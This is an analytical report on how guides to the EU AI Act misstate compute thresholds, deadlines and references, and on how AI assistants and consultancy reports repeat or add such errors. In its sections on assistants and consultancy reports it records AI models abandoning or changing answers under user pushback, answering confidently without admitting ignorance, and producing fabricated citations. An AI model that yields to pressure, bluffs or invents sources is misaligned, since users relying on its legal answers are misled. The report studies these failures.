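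No guide is known to have copied these mistakes, but guide writers can make the same kind of mistake on their own. For example, Chambers cited Article 3(36) for the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which is in Article 3(63). A reader who looks up Article 3(36) will find the definition of biometric verification and probably guess that someone swapped the digits.

Readers can't easily tell from the European Commission's website whether it has corrected the guidelines. The July document was formally an approval of the content of draft guidelines. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers that approval in English and, separately, the guidelines in all 24 official EU languages. The page is still dated 18 July 2025 and mentions no corrections, so a lawyer who saved the first English file would have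 to compare it with the current one line by line to find any changes. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models*, an entry in a database that lawyers might use to follow such changes, lists the July text as adopted and ends its timeline there. The trade site PPC Land also hosts a copy of the July text, with the wrong references.

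A correction could create new errors. If the Commission removed the three accidental numbers, the definition would move from paragraph 118 to paragraph 115, and guides that had correctly cited paragraph 118 would be wrong.

### Figures from the draft

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the guidelines in April and May 2025. A week after the consultation opened, the law firm Wilson Sonsini published an alert, *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* (2025), which correctly reported that the draft presumed a generative model to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 FLOP.

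In July the Commission raised the figure to 10^23. It explained in a footnote that several of its example models had used less, but that academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. It decided that such models did not represent the ones the Act should cover. The footnote doesn't give the old figure, so a reader who has seen 10^22 in a guide cannot learn from the final text where it came from.

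The choice between the two figures matters for small models. The 3.8-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, is above the draft threshold but below the final one.

The rule for companies that modify someone else's model changed much more. According to Wilson Sonsini, the draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of 10^22. The final threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on 10 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That exceeds the draft threshold but is a five-hundredth of the final one, which is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. If the company relied on the April alert today, it would write technical documentation and a copyright policy that the Commission does not expect from it.

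Another alert on the draft, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* from the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, described the threshold as a third of the original model's training compute and gave this as roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Both can be true only if the original model took about 10^22 FLOP to train. The description now happens to match the final rule, but the figure matches the draft, so a reader who checks the description against the guidelines might well trust the figure too.

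No known guide written after July 2025 gives 10^22 as the current figure. The draft figures seem to survive only in older alerts that are still online, and it would be unfair to call these misstatements. Wilson Sonsini, for example, dated its alert and wrote in the first sentence that the guidelines were a draft, but after that called them "the guidelines", as lawyers do once they have defined a term. A paragraph copied from the middle of the alert into a memo would therefore not show that the figures were provisional. The PDF also has a 2026 copyright line and no note about the final guidelines.

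The draft is also still available. Open Future (2025), a think tank, hosts the consultation paper, in which the Commission described what its guidelines "will build on". Readers can easily tell from the future tense that this isn't the final text.

Guides to the final guidelines are more useful when they give the old threshold as well as the new one, because a compliance officer who finds 10^22 in an old checklist then knows it is out of date and not a competing interpretation. Bird & Bird told readers that the threshold had risen tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compared the draft and final positions in a table two weeks after the guidelines came out.

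The Commission's final text also contains what looks like a remnant of the draft. Paragraph 17 calls 10^23 part of an "indicative criterion", but paragraph 64 refers to the threshold for a model "being presumed to be a general-purpose AI model". The two differ because a presumption normally leaves the provider to prove the opposite. A guide that calls the figure a presumption departs from paragraph 17, the main passage, but it would be harsh to call that a misstatement when the writer could cite paragraph 64.

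### The 2026 amendment

The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules came so late that even a well-maintained guide could have been wrong for a while. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. Until then the old date was still legally in force, although guides should have mentioned the coming change.

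The amendment postponed some dates and left others alone:

| Rules | Date before the amendment | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
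| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A guide can therefore be wrong because nobody updated it after the delay, or because its author applied the delay to everything. Orrick's November 2025 alert has the first problem, and changing a sentence would not fix it because the old date is in the title. Tech Jacks Solutions made the second mistake when it put 12 general-purpose models under the December 2027 date. Euronews and Stan avoided that mistake when they covered the Commission's new powers in early August.

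Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives the new high-risk dates correctly, three days after the amendment took effect. It also explains a consequence that an editor could easily miss when replacing one date with another. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so postponing the rules also postpones this cut-off. Under the old timetable, a CV-sorter launched in October 2026 would have been subject to the high-risk rules from the first day. Now the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly from December 2027 onwards. Mayer Brown considered it unclear whether public authorities benefit from the postponement in the same way.

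A guide to a proposed law can also become wrong when the final text changes. Mayer Brown gives 2 December 2026 as the date for the duty to watermark AI-generated content and notes that the Commission had originally proposed 2 February 2027. A company that took the date from a guide to the proposal and never checked it again would start two months late.

### Did the Commission issue new guidelines in 2026?

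The opening list in Mayer Brown's update says the Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI on 18 July 2026, but further down the update dates them to 28 April 2026. At least one of these dates must be wrong, and probably both are.

The Commission published guidelines with the same scope on 18 July 2025, exactly a year before the first date. That version already contained everything Mayer Brown reports, including the 10^23 threshold (which lacks its superscript in the text copy) and the exemptions for open-source models. A firm writing about a second version would surely have mentioned what was new. The other items in the opening list are all from 2026, so it would have been easy to type the wrong year.

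The April date is harder to explain. Mayer Brown's description closely resembles the Commission's web page for providers, including the phrase about helping people "understand whether the obligations apply to them". That page doesn't give a publication date for the guidelines, so a lawyer summarising it would have had to find the date elsewhere. The Commission may have last edited the page on 28 April, but this is only a guess.

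The error probably does little harm, because Mayer Brown also wrote that the duties were already in force. But a company that classified its models in 2025 might look for a document that apparently does not exist, or conclude that it has to classify them again.

### What happens to copies

Law firms often let other sites republish their alerts, which helps them reach readers who would never visit the firm's own site. On 30 July 2025, within a week of its original publication, the legal publishing site Mondaq republished the WilmerHale post that had defined training compute as operations per second. The copy presumably has the same error. According to Mondaq, the article is especially popular in the United States, where readers are probably less likely than Europeans to have the Act at hand.

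Republication can also take a guide outside its original field. Roussanov (2025), in *Commission Guidelines For Providers Of General-purpose AI Models*, explained the same guidelines for the law firm Arnold & Porter, and Mondaq filed the article under food, drugs, healthcare and life sciences. A hospital's lawyer may know medical devices well but have no reason to question a guide if it gave the wrong unit of computing.

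If WilmerHale corrected its post, Mondaq's copy would stay wrong until someone there changed it or the two sites synchronised their texts. WilmerHale could ask for the change, but it would have to remember every site that had reprinted the post. Search engines have also stored the WilmerHale and Arnold & Porter articles under different Mondaq addresses, neither of which is the site's main one. These addresses may well draw on one database, in which case one correction would fix them all, but search engines could keep the old version for longer.

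Errors can survive in copies after the original is corrected. The best evidence of this comes from a news story about compute thresholds. The Associated Press apparently corrected the unit in its story, but ABC News and SecurityWeek still have the old version. Corrections are even less likely to spread when a publisher makes them silently. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu was apparently corrected, but it had no notice to alert people who had copied the earlier version. Such copies can also end up in AI training data.

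A copy can become outdated even if the original never contained an error. In July 2025, the Sorbonne's AI centre in Paris reproduced the European Commission's page for providers. In a version of the page that a search engine stored that August, the Commission told providers of systemic-risk models to notify it by e-mail. The Commission now requires them to use EU SEND, a platform meant to keep submissions confidential. In May 2026, the Sorbonne's copy still had the previous summer's wording.

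This could matter to a provider that has two weeks to give notice. An e-mail would probably reach someone who could redirect it, but it might contain the compute estimate for a model the provider has not yet announced. The Sorbonne at least dated its copy and linked to the original, so a provider could check the instruction before sending anything.

### Does the search for clients cause errors?

Law firms publish alerts partly to attract clients. Mayer Brown ends its update by offering "coordinated and comprehensive guidance", and Wilson Sonsini ends with the names of four lawyers to contact. Mondaq introduces each firm with a short advertisement for its size and expertise.

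These closing lines show that the firms want business, but not that they were careless or exaggerated the law to get it. If exaggeration were the main cause, most errors should make the law look stricter or more urgent than it is. WilmerHale's claim that the Commission could enforce the rules in the first year fits this, but its "per second" error makes the law look far more lenient. Mayer Brown had nothing to gain from getting the year of the guidelines wrong. Several firms also told clients that fine-tuning a model rarely makes them a provider, which is unlikely to have brought the firms more work.

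Organisations with nothing to sell make similar mistakes. The Commission misnumbered its own paragraphs, and the European Parliament's research service gave the wrong date for the amendment's adoption. This makes it hard to blame such slips on commercial motives, although those motives may still explain some of the more alarming headlines.

Speed is a more convincing cause. BCLP published its misplaced explanation of 10^25 five days after the guidelines came out, and Mayer Brown covered four developments in one update. The Commission was also in a hurry, finishing the guidelines only two weeks before the duties began. But nobody outside these organisations knows who checked the texts or how long they had, so even this explanation is an inference from the dates.

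Publishers have good reasons to work quickly. Another week of checking would have made Mayer Brown's update miss 2 August, the date its clients were worried about. A company about to spend money rushing its high-risk paperwork unnecessarily would much rather learn the right deadline in time, even from an update with another date wrong, than get a flawless update in mid-August.

Law firms commonly add a disclaimer that an alert is general information, not legal advice. The disclaimer is fair warning, but it doesn't help readers find errors because it applies equally to every sentence. It may also make writers less careful, though there is no evidence of this for guides to AI law.

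Incentives probably matter more after publication. A new alert gives a firm something to send to clients, while correcting a year-old one takes a lawyer's time and brings in little. BCLP's error and Wilson Sonsini's draft figures both remain on pages with 2026 copyright lines, though website software often updates those lines automatically. Neither firm has explained why it left the text alone. A good reason for leaving a dated alert unchanged is that it records what the firm told its clients at the time, and rewriting it would falsify that record. A line at the top with a link to the final guidelines would preserve the record and warn readers.

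## Do AI assistants add errors or remove them?

AI assistants both add and remove errors, depending mostly on what they read before answering. An assistant that looks up the current text of the AI Act can correct an outdated guide, but one that answers from memory, or from whatever pages a search returns, can repeat the guide's mistake to someone who never saw the guide.

### A competition with 110 questions

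The most direct evidence comes from a competition that regenold, a German regulatory affairs company, ran from May to August 2026. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports the results. Four companies and a university lab entered assistants they had built for regulatory work. The organisers compared these with three general systems: OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with web search, gpt-5.5 with a simple program that fetched five excerpts from the official text of the Act, and an older model with built-in search, whose maker they did not name. No entrant saw the questions in advance.

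The questions ranged from the Act's definition of "risk" to a case about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, fine-tunes a licensed AI system and puts its own brand on it. For each question, an author listed up to five points that a correct answer had to contain. Another model, gpt-5.4, marked each point as a pass or a fail, and repeated the marking three times. An answer counted as fully correct only if it passed every point.

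| Assistant | Fully correct, single question | Fully correct, after pushback | Exact references found, single question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
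| Older model with built-in search | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

On single questions, the top four are only about one question apart. Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems on the organisers' overall score, which combined correctness, references, brevity, tone and speed. Their lead came mainly from shorter answers and more precise references. A company that cared only about correctness would have done about as well with a general model and a copy of the Act.

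In the pushback round, the user asked the question at the end of a long conversation, then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. The best assistants lost a few points at most, although sycophantic assistants could be expected to abandon correct answers after such an objection. The older model with built-in search improved, apparently because the objection led it to revise weak answers.

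The answers passed 99.2% of the checks for professional tone, so a reader couldn't tell from the style whether an answer came from the assistant that failed a tenth of the questions or the one that failed more than a third.

### "Limited risk" and other recurring failures

One question asked for all the risk categories in the AI Act. The Act prohibits some practices, regulates high-risk systems and, in Article 50, imposes transparency duties on certain other systems, such as chatbots. Many writers call this last group "limited risk", and an answer that used the term was expected to explain that it is not a legal definition. Eight systems answered the question in two rounds, and each answer was marked three times. Answers failed on this point in 33 of the 48 markings.

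An assistant could easily have picked this up from published explanations of the Act. The consultancy Forvis Mazars says the Act "recognises four different levels of risk", including limited risk. The law firm A&O Shearman refers to a "list of limited-risk AI systems". The Austrian regulator RTR uses "limited" in an infographic and "low" in the text beside it. The European Commission also explains the Act through four levels, as Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*.

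The label "limited risk" is a reasonable simplification, but it misleads readers who take it for a legal category and assume that each system belongs in only one. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk, and it must also tell them that they are talking to a machine. A provider that classified it as "limited risk" would tell applicants this but skip the conformity assessment.

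Davvetas and colleagues made "limited" one of four correct answers in their test, which contains 339 scenarios written by an AI model. They based the category on Articles 50 and 10, but Article 10 sets data rules for high-risk systems. An answer could be right in their test and lose a mark in regenold's, so a high score shows legal knowledge only if the answer key is correct. The assistant they tried did well on prohibited and high-risk scenarios but recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk ones.

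Most of the other common failures in the competition were omissions, similar to those in short guides. In the gas-supply case, answers usually left out deployers' duties under Article 26. Answers about whether the Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market often omitted the EU's large IT systems, which Annex X lists.

The assistants seem to have handled the compute threshold better. One question was about how a model enters the systemic-risk category, and a correct answer had to include the 10^25 presumption. That question is not among the ten they failed most often, but a related one is, about a company that uses a model above the threshold to check whether customers have e-mailed their payment confirmations. This use is not high-risk, whatever the model's training compute. The version of gpt-5.5 with excerpts said it "would not normally be high-risk", and the judge failed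 the answer for being too hesitant.

### How much do the marks prove?

That last failure looks harsh, and the failures on the two most-failed questions are even harder to defend. Both questions ask whether a system in one of the areas listed in Annex III is high-risk if it only does a narrow job, such as removing duplicate records. The judge failed nearly every system tested for answering "not necessarily" instead of a clear "no". Yet under Article 6(3) a system in these areas that profiles people is always high-risk, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. The organisers even included this rule in the conversation they used for the pushback round. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledged that these failures may partly reflect the question author's preference.

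The marking was also too lenient because the judge checked only the listed points. An assistant could therefore add a false claim without losing a mark for correctness. For example, an answer that gave the threshold as 10^25 operations "per second", as several law firms did, might well have passed.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, though 15 were about tone. The judge comes from the same developer as gpt-5.5 and may favour its answers. One person wrote the questions and a second reviewed them. Regenold paid for the competition and works in the field it was judging. It contacted about 50 organisations and five took part. Those that disliked their results could ask for anonymity.

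The organisers also used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment. An assistant that searched the web in August and gave the new high-risk dates could have lost marks even though those dates were current.

### Judging whether a system complies

Some companies also want an assistant to read their documents and tell them whether they comply with the law. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this task in *AIReg-Bench*. They had an AI model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Three people with legal training then scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act. The ten models received each excerpt with the text of the article, so they did not have to remember the law.

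The best models came close to the human scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54% of excerpts and stricter on only 2%. Leniency is more dangerous than strictness because a company that believes it complies will stop looking for problems. When Marino and colleagues told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its scores became less lenient but matched the experts' less closely.

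The experts did not always agree with each other either. They gave one credit-scoring excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5, and their overall agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test therefore measures how closely a model matches a typical legal opinion, which is not quite the same as being right. It reflects the law and the models of September 2025. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, so it provides no evidence about compute thresholds. *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli et al., 2026) found that its tool assessed risk levels well but did less well on highly technical material.

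Public compliance checkers are less impressive. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including a custom version of ChatGPT. Given the same prompt, this chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The second answer was better, but a user could also object just to get a lighter classification.

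Checkers without AI made mistakes too. One questionnaire, from the testing company TÜV, classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected real-time biometric identification, although the Act bans this only when law enforcement uses it in public places. A software company that replaced its compliance chatbot with this questionnaire could still have got the wrong answer.

### Corrections that don't reach the model

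An assistant that doesn't search has to rely on what its model learned in training, and the training data may contain errors that the authorities have since corrected. The EU publishes corrections to its laws in separate documents called corrigenda and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for these corrections in EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU acts for training legal models. For 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that could be tested (95.5%), the dataset still had the erroneous text. A high rate is to be expected, because the dataset holds the acts as first published and seems to contain no corrigenda.

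Some of the errors matter. The French version of a directive on working time in road transport required employers to keep records for "at least one year", and a corrigendum changed this to two years. In a random sample of 100 uncorrected errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding the debatable cases about scope, 20 did.

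Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, without giving them any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the superseded nor the corrected version. When they gave one of the two, it was the superseded version 45% of the time. A model said it did not know only once.

When the models saw the two passages side by side, they did no better than chance, choosing the corrected one 53% of the time. When Gracia labelled the passages with their dates and marked one as the corrigendum, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models did so at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy. A date and a clear note in a guide about what has changed would probably help an assistant as much as a human reader.

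The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Gracia reported. Six controls failed, including the first check of the search behind the 95.5% figure, which was right in only 24 of 30 cases. After Gracia changed the search rule, it was right in all 30 cases of a new check. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did nearly all the reading and judging, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked the examples and a few answers. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

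It is unclear why the models gave superseded answers. A rate of 45% is about what guessing would produce, and there were no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correction. Gracia expected a model trained on legal data that included this dataset to prefer the erroneous passages more often than the same model without that training, but it preferred them 53.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% without the training. The dataset part of the study also covers only acts published before 2022, so it provides no direct evidence about the AI Act.

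### AI-generated errors in consultancy reports

Consultants use AI for research and writing, and several of the resulting errors have become public. The best-known case is Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI.

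Other cases followed:

- In Canada, a Deloitte report on a provincial health service's staff shortages cited fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. A watchdog later said that it could not investigate, as Brake (2026) reported in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*.
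- KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that it had released in October 2025. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, wrote that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found fabrications and mangled citations in it.
- Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund over a report on universities with fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*.
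- The mayor of Wellington said that AI had written "large chunks" of a Deloitte report on council staffing, as Cross (2026) reported in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*. The errors included double-counted staff, which people are quite capable of producing without AI.

None of these reports was a guide to AI law, and no error in such a guide is known to have come from an AI tool. But the public cases are probably a poor sample of the errors AI adds. Anyone can expose a fake reference by searching for the work and finding that it does not exist. A wrong article number or outdated deadline in an AI-written alert would look just like a hurried lawyer's mistake.

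### When does an assistant correct a guide?

The clearest evidence comes from German law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 115 questions about provisions that changed after two models' training data ended. One is about a tenant who e-mails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. Such an objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but since then an e-mail has been enough.

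| What the model could use | Correct outcome, ChatGPT-5.1 | Correct outcome, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes in the version in force on the relevant date | 83% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so the models did worse from memory than random guessing. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer for lack of information. Web search helped, but much less than a collection of statutes that the software had filtered by date. Even with the right text, the models' legal reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

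Newer models search better, and in regenold's competition gpt-5.5 did almost as well on single questions with web search as with excerpts from the Act. But that competition didn't test recent amendments, and web search did badly on those in the German study. If a company asks when its CV-sorter must comply, a model trained before July 2026 could easily answer from memory and give August 2026 instead of the correct date, December 2027. A web search might find either the Commission's current text or Orrick's outdated alert.

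Outdated documents can also make models abandon correct answers, according to research cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). The paper also cites a test in which models had to work a single amendment into a statute and produced exactly the right text only half the time. An assistant that has the 2024 Act and the July amendment, but no consolidated version, has to do the same task.

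The safest design is an assistant that uses the consolidated law, identifies the date the question is about and quotes the provision so that the user can check it. RTR's public chatbot answers questions about the AI Act using retrieved documents, and RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* page describes the answers as initial assistance without legal consequences. Even an assistant that relies on official sources could repeat the wrong cross-references in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

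## How often are guides wrong?

Nobody seems to have measured how often guides to AI law are wrong. Searches of the web and a large preprint archive found no studies of errors in law-firm alerts or press coverage of the AI Act, though a law journal could contain one that both searches missed. The closest published error rates are for AI legal research tools. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reported that these tools hallucinated in at least one in six test queries.

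### Why a collection of errors gives no rate

Examples of misstatements show that errors exist, but not how common they are. Someone who searches for "10^25 operations per second" will mostly find pages with that error, whether there are 50 guides to the AI Act online or 5,000. The search can find some or all of the guides that are wrong, but it can't show how many are right.

The wording of a search can also bias the result in a guide's favour. Searching for "guidelines define" leads to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which presents 10^23 FLOP as part of a definition and mentions no exceptions. Searching for "indicative criterion" leads to Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide that correctly explains the exception for narrow models. Each search mostly returns guides that use the phrase, so neither text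 should be included in a count.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Anyone who knows what a FLOP is can quickly see that "per second" is a mistake, but a reader will notice a missing exception only if they already know about it or compare the guide with the law.

### A count of fifteen guides

A small count can at least avoid the bias that comes from searching for errors. For this count, the search query was "European Commission guidelines general-purpose AI models July 2025 law firm summary", with close variants. The search returned twenty guides from July and August 2025. Some have no printed date but can be dated from their content.

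The count includes fifteen guides. Nine are by law firms: Bird & Bird, DAC Beachcroft, DLA Piper (on Technology's Legal Edge), Freshfields, Orrick, Paul Weiss, Slaughter and May, Steptoe and WilmerHale. The others are the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article from Chambers, a news item from EUbusiness, a post on the legal blog network LexBlog, SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) and CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

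For the remaining five guides, the count covers only the opening passage, and none of these passages discusses the points below. The five are the Arnold & Porter article by Roussanov, Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines for suppliers of general AI models*, MLex's *EU Commission issues guidance on AI Act rules for general-purpose models* (2025), LUMSA's *EU guidelines to assist providers of general‑purpose AI (GPAI) models' compliance*, and a summary on the site RegImpact.

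| Point | A guide is right if it | Right | Overstated | Wrong | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | treats the threshold as a total ("FLOPS" is fine unless the guide calls it a speed) | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Exponent | gives 10^23 or 10^25 correctly (superscripts lost in copying don't count as errors) | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Status of 10^23 | presents it as an indication, or allows exceptions both above and below it | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
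| Who designates models | names the Commission | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Start of enforcement | gives August 2026 and nothing earlier | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the fifteen guides, WilmerHale's and Chambers', contain a clear error. Both wrongly give the unit as a speed, and both make a mistake about enforcement. WilmerHale gives the right date but says the Commission could enforce the rules in some cases before then. Chambers calls 2 August 2025 the Act's "enforcement date", although this may just mean the date when the duties began. Chambers also gives no threshold, so a reader could hardly apply the wrong unit.

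Four more guides, from SCL, EUbusiness, Steptoe and artificialintelligenceact.eu, overstate the 10^23 criterion. The artificialintelligenceact.eu guide is a borderline case because it allows exceptions above the figure but not below it. The five guides from Bird & Bird, DAC Beachcroft, Freshfields, Orrick and Paul, Weiss get all five points right.

### How uncertain is the result?

Two guides out of fifteen is 13%, but so small a sample is compatible with very different true rates. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval:

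(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of guides with an error, n is the number of guides, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two errors in fifteen guides, the interval runs from 4% to 38%. Counting overstatements as errors raises the share to six in fifteen (40%), with an interval of 20% to 64%. A slightly larger sample would narrow the interval only a little. Six errors in twenty guides, for example, would give about 15% to 52%. None of the nine guides that say who designates models gets it wrong, but that result is still consistent with a true error rate of almost 30%.

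These intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes a random sample of guides. The guides came from a search engine, which ranks pages by its own criteria, and the words "law firm" in the query favoured one type of publisher. The fifteen results did not include BCLP's alert or the Reuters story, which covered the same guidelines and contained errors. The count is therefore only an illustration, and 13% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of guides to the AI Act.

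The guides are not independent of each other either. EUbusiness and EU Reporter print the same sentence about what the guidelines "define", next to the same quotation from a Commission vice-president, and SCL's sentence is nearly identical. All three almost certainly took it from the Commission's press release. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary from the day the guidelines came out, contains the overstatement too. It says that a model "is considered to be" general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP if it can generate the listed kinds of output, and leaves out the word "indicative". This is a good reason to separate overstatements from clear errors, since a journalist who trusted the Commission's own summary would have repeated its overstatement.

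The count also uses the current versions of the guides. It might have been three wrong units instead of two before the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview was apparently corrected.

### What counts as an error?

The result depends on what counts as an error at least as much as on chance. Some guide or news story was already known to have gotten each of the five points in the table wrong, so these points are probably harder to get right than an average sentence. But the table leaves out mistakes on other points, and several of the guides with good scores contain some.

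DAC Beachcroft got all five points right but cited Article 3(36) instead of Article 3(63). Chambers made the same mistake, so one may have copied the other, or both may have used the same faulty source. DAC Beachcroft also misquoted Article 51, writing "Annex XII" instead of "Annex XIII". Slaughter and May placed the duty to provide documentation in Article 51 instead of Article 53. Steptoe wrote that a provider keeps its duties "If the classification is rejected", but must have meant if the Commission rejects the provider's arguments.

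Orrick and Bird & Bird, which both scored five out of five, contradict each other about what changed between the draft and the final guidelines. Orrick said the threshold for companies that modify a model stayed the same, while Bird & Bird said it changed from a fixed number to a share of the original model's compute. Bird & Bird treated the condition about a model's outputs as new, while Orrick found a version of it in the draft. Wilson Sonsini's alert on the draft supports Bird & Bird on the threshold and Orrick on the outputs condition, so Orrick and Bird & Bird each seem to have made one mistake.

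Hardly any of these slips would change what a client does, but if they count, at least ten of the fifteen guides contain an error or overstatement. The error rate for the same guides can therefore be 13%, 40% or 67%, depending on what counts as an error. If we count statements instead of guides, the rate is 6%, because four of the 64 statements the guides make on the five points are clearly wrong.

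### Can rates from medicine fill the gap?

Researchers have measured similar errors in medicine, where a finding passes from a paper to a press release and then to the news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011.

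*Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of German medical news, summarises an earlier group's results on university press releases and the related news reports. About 40% of the press releases and 36% of the news reports gave advice that the original paper did not support. A third of the releases and 39% of the news reports presented a correlation as a cause. A release would do this if it said that coffee prevents strokes when the paper found only that coffee drinkers had fewer of them. News reports tended to exaggerate when the press releases did. The same group found lower rates in press releases from journals, where 23% gave unsupported advice and 21% presented a correlation as a cause.

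The EU's press release and the 10^23 criterion fit this pattern well. A news site that copies an official text faithfully can still mislead its readers if the text itself contains an error.

Rates like these vary over time. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with press releases and news from 2014 and 2015 in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. They found that 28% of the relevant releases overstated causation in 2014 but only 13% did in 2015, after the first study had attracted wide publicity. The intervals overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), and the researchers warned that the drop might be a natural fluctuation. The news reports did not improve significantly.

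Scientific papers also misreport their sources. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that checked whether the references in medical papers supported the claims attached to them. About 25% of the references (interval 20% to 32%) did not properly support the claims, and about 12% contained a major error. Results differed a lot between studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) has since extended the work to 46 studies and 32,000 quotations. Another review, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, examined how such studies were designed and recalculated the rate. Its introduction points out that readers outside a narrow specialty are less likely to notice a wrong claim, which must also be true of an engineer who reads a legal alert.

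The quotation studies don't show that roughly a quarter of what guides say about AI law is wrong, partly because they count single references rather than whole documents. If every statement in a guide had a 12% chance of a major error, independently of the rest, a guide with five statements would have a 47% chance of containing at least one. By comparison, the small count found clear errors in 13% of guides. Guides may be more accurate than medical papers, but thresholds and dates are also much easier to copy correctly than the findings of a clinical trial.

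Exaggeration also differs from most of the errors in guides. A press release that exaggerates makes research sound more useful or more certain than it is, whereas guides make the AI Act look sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient than it is. Each press release describes its own paper, so a mistake in one has little effect on the others. Guides to the AI Act all describe the same few texts, and one carelessly worded official sentence can cause errors in several of them on the same day. Those texts also change more than published papers do, so a correct guide can be wrong a year later.

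### What would a proper study need?

A proper study would start with a sampling frame, a list of all the guides its findings are meant to cover. For example, a researcher could list everything that the 200 largest law firms, the big consultancies and the main legal news sites published about the guidelines within 60 days, then draw guides from the list at random. Saving each guide on the day it appears and again a year later would show which statements were wrong from the start and which became outdated. It would also reveal unannounced corrections.

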